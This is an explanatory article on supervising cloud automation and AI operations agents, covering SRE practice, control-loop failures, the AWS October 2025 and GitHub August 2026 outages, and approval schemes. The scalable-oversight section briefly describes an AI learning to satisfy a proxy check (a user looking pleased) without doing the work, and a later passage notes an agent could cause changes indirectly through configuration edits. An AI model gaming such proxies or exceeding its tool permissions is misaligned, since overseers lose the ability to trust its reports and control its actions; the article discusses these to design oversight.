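# Human oversight of automated cloud operations: supervising autoscalers, deployers, traffic routers and AI agents, and the changing work of site reliability engineers

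## Who operates a large online service today

Human oversight of automated cloud operations means supervising the software that keeps large online services running, and taking over when it fails. A search engine or payment system consists of many programs, each running as many copies across several data centres. Software adds and removes those copies, installs new versions and routes users' requests, mostly without human approval. Since 2025, this software has included operations agents, which are systems built on large language models that investigate faults and may carry out repairs. Engineers call the systems that users depend on "production", to distinguish them from test systems, where mistakes don't affect users.

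### The engineers and their targets

At many companies, site reliability engineers (SREs) are responsible for production. The job began at Google in 2003, when Benjamin Treynor Sloss, a software engineer, took charge of a "production team" of seven. Until then, companies had mostly left operations to system administrators, who ran what developers wrote and handled events manually, so the team had to grow with the traffic. Treynor Sloss writes in the *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book on SRE that he instead hired software engineers, who quickly get bored with manual work and can write programs to replace it. Google caps tickets, on-call duty and other manual tasks at half of an SRE's time and reserves the other half for development. An SRE on call should get no more than two events in a shift of 8 to 12 hours, because each one takes time to handle, clean up and write up properly. Other large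 companies have adopted the role, sometimes under another name, such as "production engineer" at Meta.

How reliable a service should be is a product decision, which SREs record as a service level objective (SLO). Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines an SLO as a target value or range for a measured level of service. For example, the target might be that 99.9% of requests succeed in a month. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, equivalent to 43.2 minutes of complete failure in a 30-day month, according to Google's *Availability Table*. But some part of a worldwide service is nearly always up, so Google counts successful requests instead of minutes, as *Embracing Risk* explains. With a 99.9% target, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them, an example from Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*.

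An error budget is meant to settle the conflict between developers, who want to release new features, and the people on call, who want nothing to change. Developers may take risks as long as some of the budget remains. Once they have used it up, releases can stop until the service has regained some of its budget.

Stricter availability targets leave people very little time to respond. A 99.99% target allows 4.32 minutes of complete outage a month. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) reports that a Google SRE typically has five minutes to acknowledge a page. A complete outage could therefore use up the month's allowance before anyone was required to respond. Google wrote in 2016 that "humans add latency", and this is the clearest reason why software does so much of the moment-to-moment running of production.

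### Autoscalers, deployers and traffic routers

An autoscaler changes how many machines or copies of a program serve a workload. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines, includes one. When load rises, the autoscaler starts more "pods" (a pod is roughly one running copy of a program), and when load falls, it removes them, down to a minimum that an engineer has set, as Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* explains. A shop whose traffic triples every evening might go from 20 copies to 60 and back by midnight without anyone intervening.

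A deployer releases new code or configuration, usually in stages. The first stage is often a canary, a small share of production that gets the change before the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment together with its evaluation. Software compares the canary with the unchanged machines on measures such as crash and error rates, and the release then proceeds, is rolled back, or waits for a person to review it. This comparison matters because Google traces roughly 70% of its outages to changes in a live system.

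A traffic router decides which machines or sites receive users' requests. It can spread load evenly or drain a site, which means moving all traffic away from it. According to the Google whitepaper *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, draining a "cell" (a large group of machines) at Google amounts to removing an entry from the load balancer. That makes a drain quick, and useful when one site is failing and the others are healthy. Draining is much riskier during a regional traffic peak, because the remaining sites have to carry the load. Load shifting like this often happens several times an hour.

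### Rules, trained models and agents

For a supervisor, the important differences between these systems and an operations agent lie in what each can observe, decide and change.

A controller with a fixed rule monitors a few measurements that its designers chose. In Kubernetes, controllers continuously compare the state engineers have declared (for example, forty copies of version 12 of a program) with the actual state and act to correct any difference. Each controller can change only the kind of thing it was built for. An engineer can read the rule and predict what the controller will do for any given set of measurements.

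Other controllers use a trained model instead of a fixed rule. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites Narya, a Microsoft system that predicts failures and acts early to protect virtual machines from them. Narya learns from data which action to take, so nobody can work out its next decision by reading a set of rules. But it chooses from a short list of actions, so a supervisor can review all of them in advance, and its engineers can measure whether each one worked.

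An operations agent chooses what to look at next. Zhao and colleagues' survey treats this, rather than the ability to write fluent prose, as the main difference from earlier systems. A conventional diagnostic pipeline feeds the same prepared data through the same steps for every incident. An agent that finds slow responses may trace the path of individual requests through the service, then inspect a recent release because several components still look suspicious, then call a person because the evidence doesn't show which one is at fault. The survey formally defines each step as a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a decision to stop. Any action must be one that policy allows without a new human decision, and gathering more evidence doesn't expand what is allowed, even if it makes the agent surer of its diagnosis.

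An agent's tools determine what it can change. An agent with read-only access can't change anything, but one with tools for scaling, releasing and draining can do everything the controllers above can do, in an order that nobody specified in advance.

Agents work alongside the older automation. *AI in SRE*, a shorter post by Malesevic and Heiser that accompanies the whitepaper, lists as one of Google's design principles that processes already automated successfully with conventional software don't need to be replaced. An agent will normally use a deployer to undo a release.

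It is harder to say how many agents actually operate services. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models, judging each by what it did in its evaluation rather than by what its designers intended. Fourteen only advised a person, and six investigated with read-only access. The other two could change a running system within tight limits, but neither came with a controlled comparison of outcomes in production. Google says it has gone further. In a whitepaper, Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that its agent, AI Operator, is the first responder to production alerts and has run on thousands of incidents. It carries out mitigations by itself in minor incidents but needs an SRE's consent for critical operations. The whitepaper gives no success rate, so it establishes that Google uses the agent but not how well the agent performs.

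### One incident, from alert to written review

SREs separate mitigation, which stops the harm to users, from repair, which removes the cause. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a new release of a payment service keeps objects in memory and never discards them. Memory fills up, the program stalls, and payment calls slow down. The checkout service retries them, and the added traffic slows everything further until the service misses its SLO. The alert reports slow responses, several steps away from the cause. Restarting the program empties the memory and may help for a while, but the fault remains. Rolling back the release removes it, but the incident isn't over until queues elsewhere in the system have drained and the service meets its SLO again.

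Mitigation often comes before anyone knows the cause, because users are suffering in the meantime. Google therefore tracks mean time to mitigate (MTTM) separately from mean time to repair. The table shows who or what does each step. Its last column follows a simulated incident that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, in which an engineer works with an agent from his terminal.

| Stage | Without an operations agent | With an operations agent |
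|---|---|---|
| Alert | Monitoring software pages the engineer on call | Monitoring software pages the engineer, who starts the agent |
| Investigation | The engineer opens dashboards, searches logs and looks for recent changes | The agent gathers alert data, logs and correlated measurements, and suggests a response |
| Mitigation | The engineer chooses and runs a restart, rollback, drain or increase in capacity | The agent proposes one of these, the engineer approves it, and a tool executes it |
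| Repair | An engineer finds the fault and writes a fix, a colleague reviews it, and the deployer releases it | The agent finds the fault and writes the fix, the engineer reviews it, and the deployer releases it |
| Written review | The engineer reconstructs the timeline and writes the document | The agent drafts the document at the engineer's command and files the follow-up tasks |

The agent recommends restarting the failing program. The engineer finds the plan sound and approves it, but the restart fails. The agent then notices that this program is the only one failing in its cell, which suggests that the fault is in the program's own code or settings rather than the machines. The engineer directs it to the relevant source folder, and in under two minutes it finds a logic error in a recent configuration push. It writes a change that reverts the push and adds a safeguard. The engineer has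 to review and submit that change. An automated rollout then deploys it to production, and the service recovers.

Carlesso and Medrano Llamas emphasize speed, because an engineer working alone would have lost minutes on dashboards and logs after the failed restart. But the engineer also approved the agent's first proposal, which was wrong. In this incident, the error only caused a delay. After the restart failed, nothing reduced the harm to users until the repair reached them, so the time to mitigate and the time to repair were the same. A rollback was on the list of standard mitigations from the beginning.

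An invented incident can't show how much time an agent saves, but Google has measured the effect of a more modest tool. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report the company's own figure, from a controlled comparison, that giving incident responders an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut MTTM by 10%. A person still approved and carried out every action.

Where AI Operator responds first, it begins investigating when the alert fires, and for a minor incident it may finish before any engineer is involved. After acting, it waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert hasn't cleared. When it can't find the cause, or the situation falls outside its safe limits, it calls an engineer and hands over the record of what it has tried.

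### More actions than people to check them

People stopped checking every automated action in production long ago. Before AI agents were used in operations, Google's canary-analysis service was already evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day, too many for any team to read. This was tolerable because engineers could examine a rule or test once and then rely on it in every case it covered. An AI agent reasons afresh for each action, so a supervisor who checks one action learns much less about the next.

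Meanwhile, the number of changes is rising. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that engineering organisations which use AI to write code aim to quadruple the number of changes they submit. Suppose that changes cause 70% of outages, as Google found, and that a new change is as likely to break something as an old one. Four times as many changes would then cause about three times as many outages (4 × 70% + 30% = 310%), and a team that now gets two events a shift could expect around six. Better testing might reduce that number. If it doesn't, organisations will need either many more engineers or agents that handle most incidents, and somebody will have to supervise those agents. According to the whitepaper, line-by-line review at four to ten times the volume leads to tired reviewers and rubber-stamping.

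AI researchers study the general problem under the name scalable oversight, which means methods that let a limited number of people supervise AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for them to check directly. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors. Their example was a robot that cleans offices. A user could judge its work best by inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every round of training. Training has to rely on a quicker check, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in, and a robot can learn to make the user look pleased without cleaning the office. Later research extended the term to systems that may be more capable than their supervisors.

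Production has similar signals that are easy to check. AI Operator's loop ends when the alert clears, which can happen because the agent removed the fault or because a restart has hidden it for a few hours, as with the leaking payment service. An engineer has to spend time telling the two apart, and more actions mean more cases to check without more engineers to check them.

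## How autoscalers, deployers and traffic routers act and fail

Autoscalers, deployers and traffic routers are control loops. They measure something, compare it with a target, change production and measure again. The measurement is only a proxy for what users experience, as is the cleared alert that an operations agent relies on. Each change takes time to work, and other loops may be changing the same machines in the meantime.

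Engineers build these loops to make services more reliable. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who analyses outages on his blog Surfing Complexity, argues in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* that each loop also creates new ways to fail. A controller that handles more situations has to be more complex, and the extra complexity can cause incidents that couldn't have happened without it.

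### Autoscalers

The standard autoscaler in Kubernetes follows one formula:

desired copies = ceiling(current copies × measured load ÷ target load)

The ceiling rounds fractions up. If ten copies of a program are using 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, the calculation gives 10 × 90 ÷ 60 = 15 copies, each running at 60% if the total work stays the same. By default, Kubernetes repeats the calculation every 15 seconds and does nothing if the load is within 10% of the target (here, between 54% and 66%).

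The formula treats low load as low demand, which isn't always correct. Suppose the ten copies are running at their normal 60% when a database they depend on breaks. Requests now fail immediately and take almost no processor time, so the load falls to 20%. The formula gives 10 × 20 ÷ 60 = 3.3, rounded up to 4. When the database recovers, four copies receive the work that kept ten of them 60% busy, which is 150% of their capacity. In *Autoscaling Won't Save You from Overload*, the engineer cspinetta lists the return of traffic after an outage, when the cluster has already scaled down, as one way that a sudden overload begins.

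The same broken database can instead increase the number of copies. If requests hang rather than fail, they accumulate and use more and more resources. Google's *Managing Load* explains that the autoscaler then adds copies, which send more traffic to the database and can prevent it from recovering. An overseer therefore needs to see the rate of successful requests next to the load. If load falls while errors rise, the overseer has reason to stop the autoscaler from removing copies.

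To avoid removing copies too soon, Kubernetes uses the highest copy count it has calculated in the past five minutes. In the example, all ten copies would keep running through a four-minute database failure. After five minutes, the default settings allow Kubernetes to remove six copies in a single step. An engineer can limit removals to one copy a minute, which slows the loss by a few minutes, but only setting a minimum number of copies helps in an outage that lasts an hour. With a minimum of eight, the returning load would use 75% of capacity.

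The minimum number of machines must also stay in force during a fault. *Governor*, a section of an O'Reilly book on software design, describes how Reddit's autoscaler read a partial configuration during a migration and shut down nearly every machine. A minimum stored in the same configuration could have been missing too.

Adding copies is much faster than removing them. Every 15 seconds, Kubernetes may double the number of copies or add four, whichever is more, with no waiting period. Google recommends adding faster than removing because too few copies means dropped traffic, whereas too many mostly costs money. But even a fast autoscaler won't act if its average is misleading. Suppose four of ten copies have stalled at 0% utilization while the other six are at 95%. The average is 57%, close enough to a 60% target that the autoscaler does nothing. Google's remedy is to scale on the load balancer's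 measure of capacity, which leaves out machines that aren't serving.

New copies also need machines to run on, and those take time to start. In Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on the Buildkite Aug 25 incident* (2026), Hochstein reconstructs how this delay affected Buildkite, a company that builds and tests software for its customers. A deployment filled all the spare room on Buildkite's machines just as a pool of background workers was scaling up. A second autoscaler requested more machines from Amazon. Until they arrived, the new workers couldn't start, so the measurement that had triggered the scaling didn't improve, and the first autoscaler kept requesting more workers. A maximum pool size would normally have stopped this, but engineers had set it high so that the pool wouldn't run short, and planned to lower it later.

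When the machines came online, many workers started at once and overwhelmed Buildkite's internal DNS service, which had a fixed size and translates program names into network addresses. Job dispatch, notifications and APIs failed for all customers. Engineers paused deployments and enlarged the DNS service, and customer-facing services had recovered 32 minutes after the deployment began.

The warning sign in such a case is a widening gap between the number of copies requested and the number running. If the measured load stays flat while that gap grows, requesting more copies won't help.

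Tuning can shorten the delay but can't remove it. According to slides from a Netflix talk at SREcon (2025), with tuning, recovery from a tenfold load spike took 3–4 minutes instead of 8–15. A complete outage of that length would use up most of the 4.32 minutes of downtime that a 99.99% availability target allows in a month.

A forecasting autoscaler starts machines before the load arrives. It can learn that traffic triples every evening and add capacity in the afternoon. It handles regular peaks well but is poor at predicting new events. When the mobile game Pokémon GO launched in 2016, it received nearly 50 times the traffic its developers had estimated. A forecast trained on a week with an outage may also predict a drop in traffic that doesn't recur.

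One cautious design gives Kubernetes the forecast as an additional measurement. Kubernetes calculates a number of copies for each measurement and uses the largest, so a low forecast can't remove copies that the current load requires. A high forecast can still waste money. An autoscaler that learns its whole policy from data is harder to supervise, because an engineer can't calculate its next decision with a formula. The engineer can predict only that it will stay within its fixed minimum, maximum and speed limits.

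### Deployers

How quickly a deployer can safely judge a canary against the old version is partly a question of statistics. Suppose that the old version fails 0.1% of requests and the new one 0.2%. A service with a 99.9% target can afford the old rate but not the new one. The usual approximation for the number of requests needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

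where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which means that two equally good versions will appear to differ in one test out of twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which means that the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. The answer is about 23,500 requests in each group.

A 1% canary needs 39 minutes to reach that number on a service that receives 1,000 requests a second, and six and a half hours on one that receives 100. A couple of hundred requests are enough to expose a version that fails 5% of them, but telling an error rate of 0.15% from one of 0.1% requires about 78,000 requests in each group. The formula also treats requests as independent, while real errors often come in bursts, so a deployer should usually collect more.

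A service that tests releases one at a time, for 39 minutes each, can test at most 36 a day. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect standard canaries and "soak times", the periods for which a release must run before it advances, to become bottlenecks as AI tools produce more code. They propose automated checks of a system's health that run at machine speed. These checks must still wait for users to send enough requests, though more sensitive measurements, such as response times, may shorten that wait. A team could use a larger canary, but a severe fault would then reach more users before anything reacted. It could also put more changes into each release, which makes a bad release harder to undo.

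Google calls this difficulty the Intervening Pull Request Problem, after the "pull requests" in which developers submit changes to shared code. Suppose a service has received 60 changes since its last known good version, and the twelfth is causing errors. Rolling back to that version removes the faulty change, but also the other 59. If one of those was a security patch, the rollback brings back the vulnerability it fixed.

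Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend feature flags, which are switches that turn off one part of a program without a new release. A flag works quickly, but only if a developer added one around the faulty code beforehand. Flags also multiply the states a program can be in. Ten flags allow 1,024 combinations, and no team will have tested them all. The paper also recommends fixing forward, in which AI writes a patch for the fault and the deployer releases it on top of the changes already deployed. The patch is itself untested, so someone has to decide whether to give it a full canary while users are still suffering or release it with less evidence than an ordinary change would need.

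A canary also can't detect a fault in code that it never runs. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* quotes Google's explanation of its large cloud outage in June 2025. Google had released the faulty code region by region, but only a particular policy change could trigger the code, and no stage of the release included that change. The failure came two weeks later.

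A canary test can't stop a bad change if the deployer mishandles its result. *Managing Systems in an Age of Dynamic Complexity* (Nolan, 2019) describes an outage in April 2016 that began when Google removed one unused block of network addresses. A bug in the automation removed every address block belonging to Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual machines. The canary test detected the problem, but the deployer mishandled the signal and continued rolling out the configuration from site to site. Probes from outside kept succeeding until the last site dropped out, because the remaining sites answered for the missing ones. Compute Engine then lost its external connections for 18 minutes.

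A record of passed canaries gives an overseer only weak evidence of safety unless it shows how many requests each pass was based on. Occasionally releasing a deliberately broken version to a test canary is also worthwhile, to confirm that a failed comparison stops the rollout.

### Traffic routers

A traffic router monitors which machines and sites are healthy and how much capacity they have left. Google's front-end servers stop sending requests to a machine that refuses them or doesn't answer health checks in time. Google's global load balancer can automatically drain a whole failed cluster. Rerouting can be slower if the router works by changing DNS records, because users' devices may keep using the old address until their stored copy expires. This is one reason Google's public load balancer doesn't rely on DNS.

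Five sites running at 70% of capacity carry 3.5 sites' worth of load. If one site is drained, the remaining four run at 87.5%. If two are drained, the remaining three would need to run at 117%.

Suppose that a maintenance system and a traffic router each start draining a different site in the same minute. Each checks beforehand that the other four sites can carry the load. Both calculations are correct, but the two drains together leave only three sites, and the service is overloaded. A single check that counts drains already in progress would block one of them.

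An overseer should therefore watch both the current load and what the load would be after the next loss. A service can survive the loss of *k* of its *n* sites only if its load is at or below (*n* − *k*) ÷ *n* of capacity. With five sites and two possible losses, the limit is 60%, so a load of 70% is too high.

Health checks can turn such an overload into a collapse. A site at 117% of capacity responds slowly, and a router that treats slow responses as failures will stop sending it traffic, leaving two sites at 175% of capacity. In a talk published by InfoQ, Netflix engineers describe the same sequence among single machines. When one machine fails its health check, the others take on its work, and the failure can spread before autoscaling adds capacity.

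Large services run several control systems with different tasks, and Nolan thinks it is probably impossible to list in advance all the ways they might affect one another, even when all of them work properly. One of her examples is a Google Cloud outage in June 2019 that lasted over three hours. Two configuration errors and a bug allowed a system that managed data-centre maintenance to shut down many copies of the software that controlled the network. She also points out that automation distances engineers from the systems they run, so they understand normal operation less well and have more trouble diagnosing failures.

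### Overloads that outlast their cause

A service can stay overloaded after the original cause of the overload has gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure, and retries are a common cause. Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Users' apps wait one second for an answer, then try again, up to twice. A network fault lasting several seconds leaves a queue of requests. The service works through them in order, but by the time it reaches each one, the app has stopped waiting for it. Every answer arrives too late, so the apps send every request three times, and the service receives 2,400 a second. Users get no answers even though the network has recovered and the service is working at full speed.

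Adding machines would end this only if capacity rose above 2,400 requests a second. Otherwise, responders have to turn users away. Because each new request turns into three, the queue shrinks only if the service admits fewer than 333 new requests a second. The service has 25% more capacity than it normally needs, but responders must still refuse more than half of the normal traffic and then let users back gradually. Discarding the queue can also break the cycle, because the service can then answer new requests in time.

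This happened to Pokémon GO in 2016. The app retried failed requests immediately, so bursts of errors made many phones retry at once. According to Google, the spikes reached 20 times the previous peak. Slow responses from the game's servers also triggered a fault that halved the worldwide capacity of Google's load balancer, which slowed other customers' services too. Google's SREs moved the game to a separate pool of load balancers and limited how much of its traffic they accepted. Niantic, the developer, later made the app wait longer after each failure and added a random delay so that phones would retry at different times.

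### The AWS outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) combined most of these problems. It began in the automation for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes only conventional software, with no language model involved.

DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which direct users to its load balancers. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan for these records. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, run independently in different locations and put the plans into effect. AWS uses three so that one can fail without stopping the updates. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

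1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached the main address for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was now out of date.
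4. The fast Enactor finished and started its clean-up, which deletes plans that are many generations old. It deleted the old plan that had just come into use.
5. The main address now had an empty record, and the missing plan left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another one.

This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, after which programs looking up the address couldn't connect to DynamoDB. Engineers identified DNS as the source after 50 minutes. They also had to repair some of their own tools, and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes as old DNS records expired.

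By then the failure had spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a "lease" on each physical server and renews it with a check every few minutes. The checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. A server without a lease can't accept new virtual machines. When DynamoDB recovered, the software tried to renew leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that the renewals timed out before finishing. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

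AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because the overload sustained itself after the database had recovered. Engineers had no established recovery procedure. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected management machines, which emptied those machines' queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the original fault ended.

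New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. AWS's load balancers put some of these machines into service before their network was ready, so health checks failed even where the underlying equipment was healthy. The results alternated between failure and success, so the system kept removing capacity and putting it back. This extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that withdrew capacity from entire zones. Some applications no longer had enough machines to carry their load.

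Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. For almost three hours, the automatic failover, which was meant to protect customers from failed machines, removed healthy ones. Engineers switched it off at 9:36 a.m., which returned healthy capacity to service, and turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered. In Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, engineers held back background work so that requests someone was waiting on could go first.

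AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it began. The empty DNS record and its immediate effects account for less than three of those hours. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race between them. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover, a safeguard that doesn't require anyone to foresee why the checks might be wrong.

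### GitHub's capacity failures of August 2026

GitHub, where developers store and test code, had five incidents in August 2026. In three of them it ran out of capacity, according to its availability report for that month (GitHub, 2026). As at AWS, ordinary controllers and ordinary load were enough to cause failures without a bad decision by a language model. AI may still have added to the load. Gergely's *AI load breaks GitHub* links the company's reliability problems to AI load.

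On August 6, GitHub deployed a new version of a service that creates jobs for GitHub Actions, its system for running tests and other automated tasks. The new code was fine, though GitHub rolled it back to make sure. But replacing the running copies briefly reduced capacity at one site, and traffic moved to other sites that were already near their limits, which failed in turn. A bug then assigned cancelled jobs to the machines that run Actions jobs, and they kept retrying those instead of taking real work. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. Hochstein concludes in *GitHub has another tough day* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) that a deployment is an operational change whatever code it contains, because a system has less capacity while it is replacing its parts. A canary that compares only the old and new code can miss this drop in capacity.

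On August 17, GitHub's traffic reached a new peak, and a "sidecar" at one data centre, a helper program that runs beside a service and handles its network traffic, reached its limit. The autoscaler didn't add capacity because a misconfigured policy monitored the main service but not the sidecar, according to GitHub's status page (GitHub, 2026). Four load-balancer machines then ran out of capacity, and logins and other authentication began to fail. About 20% of web and API requests were failing at the peak.

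The Kubernetes documentation warns of a similar blind spot. The autoscaler normally adds up the resources that all the programs in a pod use. If the main program is using 45 of its 90 units and the sidecar all 10 of its 10, the total is 55%, below a 60% target, although the sidecar is full. Engineers can set the autoscaler to watch one program at a time, but that may not be enough if it watches the wrong resource. Hochstein cites a 2021 incident at Slack in which a service was full because all its threads were waiting for slow replies, while its processors were mostly idle.

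Retries again prolonged the failure. A bug in Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, raised traffic to one authentication service from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. GitHub couldn't update every developer's editor during the outage, so its engineers paused the four saturated load balancers, reduced retries in GitHub's own software, blocked the editor's requests and then readmitted them gradually. Full recovery took 7 hours and 47 minutes. Hochstein observes in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) that the status page alternated between announcements that engineers had identified the problem and reports of more trouble.

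GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, wrote in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) that no code or configuration change had caused either outage and that both were capacity failures. Monthly commits, the changes that developers save to GitHub, had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. The headline of ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements* pointed instead to the autoscaling policy. The two accounts are compatible, since a policy can be wrong for a long time before there is enough traffic to expose the error.

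Hochstein agrees that GitHub should fix the policy, but he thinks concentrating on it is a mistake. He borrows the term "component substitution fallacy" from David Woods, a safety researcher, for the belief that reliability comes from finding and replacing defective parts. In a talk excerpted in Surfing Complexity's *Missing the forest for the trees* (2023), Woods argues that every organisation has limited time and money, so its systems always contain weak parts. Hochstein adds that if defects were enough to bring a system down, it would be down already. An explanation of the incident also has to cover how the new traffic, the policy, the sidecar, the retries, the load balancers and the authentication system interacted. He finds a faulty policy unsurprising because each service needs its own, the engineers who write it are rarely autoscaling experts, and only a load test can really check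 it.

Another GitHub incident that month supports him. A better policy might have prevented the outage of August 17, but it wouldn't have helped on August 26, when a burst of events overloaded a shared database that was already near its limit. Moving to a replica helped only briefly. Engineers limited incoming work by hand, but their first limits were too loose to protect the database, and they had to raise the limits slowly afterwards. GitHub now plans an automatic circuit breaker that will cut incoming work when the database shows signs of stress. The breaker will react faster than a person, but it will also add another control loop acting on the same traffic.

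## Deciding which actions wait for a person

GitHub's planned circuit breaker will be another program that changes production without human approval. A large service already has many such programs, and no team can approve every change they make. To choose which changes should wait for approval, a team first needs a list of the possible changes.

### Listing the actors and their changes

The list needs an entry for every autoscaler, deployer, traffic router, scheduled script and operations agent. Each entry records what the actor can change, on which systems, how quickly, how to stop it and who owns it. Permissions are a better basis for the list than design documents, because an actor can do whatever its credentials allow. An agent using an engineer's login can do everything the engineer can, and the logs won't show which of them made a change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore want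 every agent to have its own identity and to receive access only when it needs it.

For an operations agent, the entry is mostly a list of tools. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes such a registry for agents that repair a cloud provider's network. The registry lists the minimum permission each tool needs and whether running the tool twice has the same effect as running it once. The second item matters when an agent retries a command, because retrying "add 20 copies" can add 40 copies of a service, while retrying "set the total to 20" does no harm.

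An agent can indirectly cause changes that it has no tool to make. For example, an agent that can't remove copies of a program but can edit configuration files could lower the autoscaler's minimum from eight copies to one. The autoscaler would then remove copies when load next falls. The list should therefore include what controllers will do in response to each change.

### Sorting the changes

The team can then sort the changes by how easily someone can reverse them, how much of the service they can harm, how quickly the harm occurs, and how current conditions affect these three factors.

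Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, turned the first two into numbers. They placed a filter between a language model and a small test application, and gave each type of action a reversibility score from 0 to 1. Configuration rollbacks scored 0.90, limits on incoming requests 0.45, traffic shifts 0.30, drains 0.20 and restarts 0.10. Restarts are a routine repair, but they scored lowest because nobody can recover what a program held in memory before a restart. They are usually acceptable because their blast radius is small, meaning they affect few users.

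To estimate the blast radius, the filter simulates the action on a replica of the application. For each service within three steps of the target, it multiplies the service's traffic weight by the fraction of the simulation in which the service is degraded, then adds up the results. It combines the two measures as follows:

rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the proposed actions) × (1 − reversibility)

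Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically, and the rest go to a person. A drain with half the largest blast radius scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so it runs automatically.

The formula has two weaknesses. A configuration rollback can never score below 0.9, however many services it disrupts. Because the blast radius is relative, a restart scores 0.1 when it is the only proposal, even if it would affect hardly anyone. An absolute limit avoids both problems. Malik's system blocks any action above a set blast radius and refers it to a person.

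Sending more actions to people can reduce harm but also slow recovery. When Cai and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%. But the share of actions that went to a person rose from 5% to 80%, and the share of trials that recovered within five minutes fell from 94% to 65%. They tested only five types of fault, on one application, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

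The speed of harm matters because reversing an action doesn't always reverse its consequences. Anyone with the right access can rewrite a DNS record in seconds, but an empty record at AWS in October 2025 started an outage that lasted more than fourteen hours. A release that slowly leaks memory may give engineers hours to notice the problem and roll it back.

An action's class can change with current conditions. If five sites each run at 40% of capacity at night, draining one raises the other four to 50%. In the evening, when all five run at 85%, the same drain raises the other four to 106%. The risk assessment that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe therefore accounts for the time of day, other incidents, releases in progress and the remaining error budget. Software should repeat this assessment immediately before the action, because an approval can go out of date, as the DNS Enactor's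 check did at AWS.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adds two criteria from security work: whether anyone can verify the result, and whether an attacker could influence the decision. It is hard for an outsider to provoke a restart triggered by a processor measurement, but it may be easier if the trigger is text in a log that users can write to.

### Five forms of human involvement

Approval is only one form of oversight, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching the form to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The main forms differ most in what happens if nobody responds.

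| Form | If nobody responds | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The action doesn't happen | It can prevent harm | Users may suffer during the wait |
| A delay in which a person may veto | The action goes ahead | The wait has a fixed limit | Silence may mean that nobody was looking |
| Notice afterwards | The action has already happened | It adds no delay, and a person can still undo the change | Harm may already have begun |
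| Review of a sample | Most actions pass unseen | It takes little time and reveals repeated errors | It misses most single errors |
| No review | The action stands | It costs nothing | Errors come to light only through their effects |

Requiring human approval suits irreversible changes that can wait. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a request that times out either ends the action or puts it on hold, so the action never proceeds without approval. This is the right default for deleting data. During an outage, however, one unanswered request can leave users without service, so the request should pass to a second engineer after a few minutes.

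With a veto period, the action goes ahead unless someone objects, so it works only if someone sees the message in time. At 3 a.m., an on-call engineer may take five minutes just to acknowledge a page, so a two-minute veto period could end before they see the message. A day's warning before software removes machines that seem unused gives their owners time to object.

An automated system can make a change first and notify a person afterwards if the person can undo the change before it does much damage, as when the system adds copies of a program. The notice is more useful if it includes the command that reverses the change.

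Sampling is better at finding repeated mistakes than at stopping individual ones. If engineers review a random 5% of an agent's actions, they have a 95% chance of missing any one mistake. But if the agent keeps making the same mistake, they have an even chance of seeing it at least once in 14 occurrences and a 95% chance in 59. Rare, risky actions need a higher sampling rate, because otherwise the sample will consist almost entirely of routine actions such as restarts.

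An autoscaler that adds and removes copies within fixed limits can reasonably run without any review of its actions, because engineers have already examined its rule and limits. Skipping review is harder to justify for an agent that chooses its own sequence of steps.

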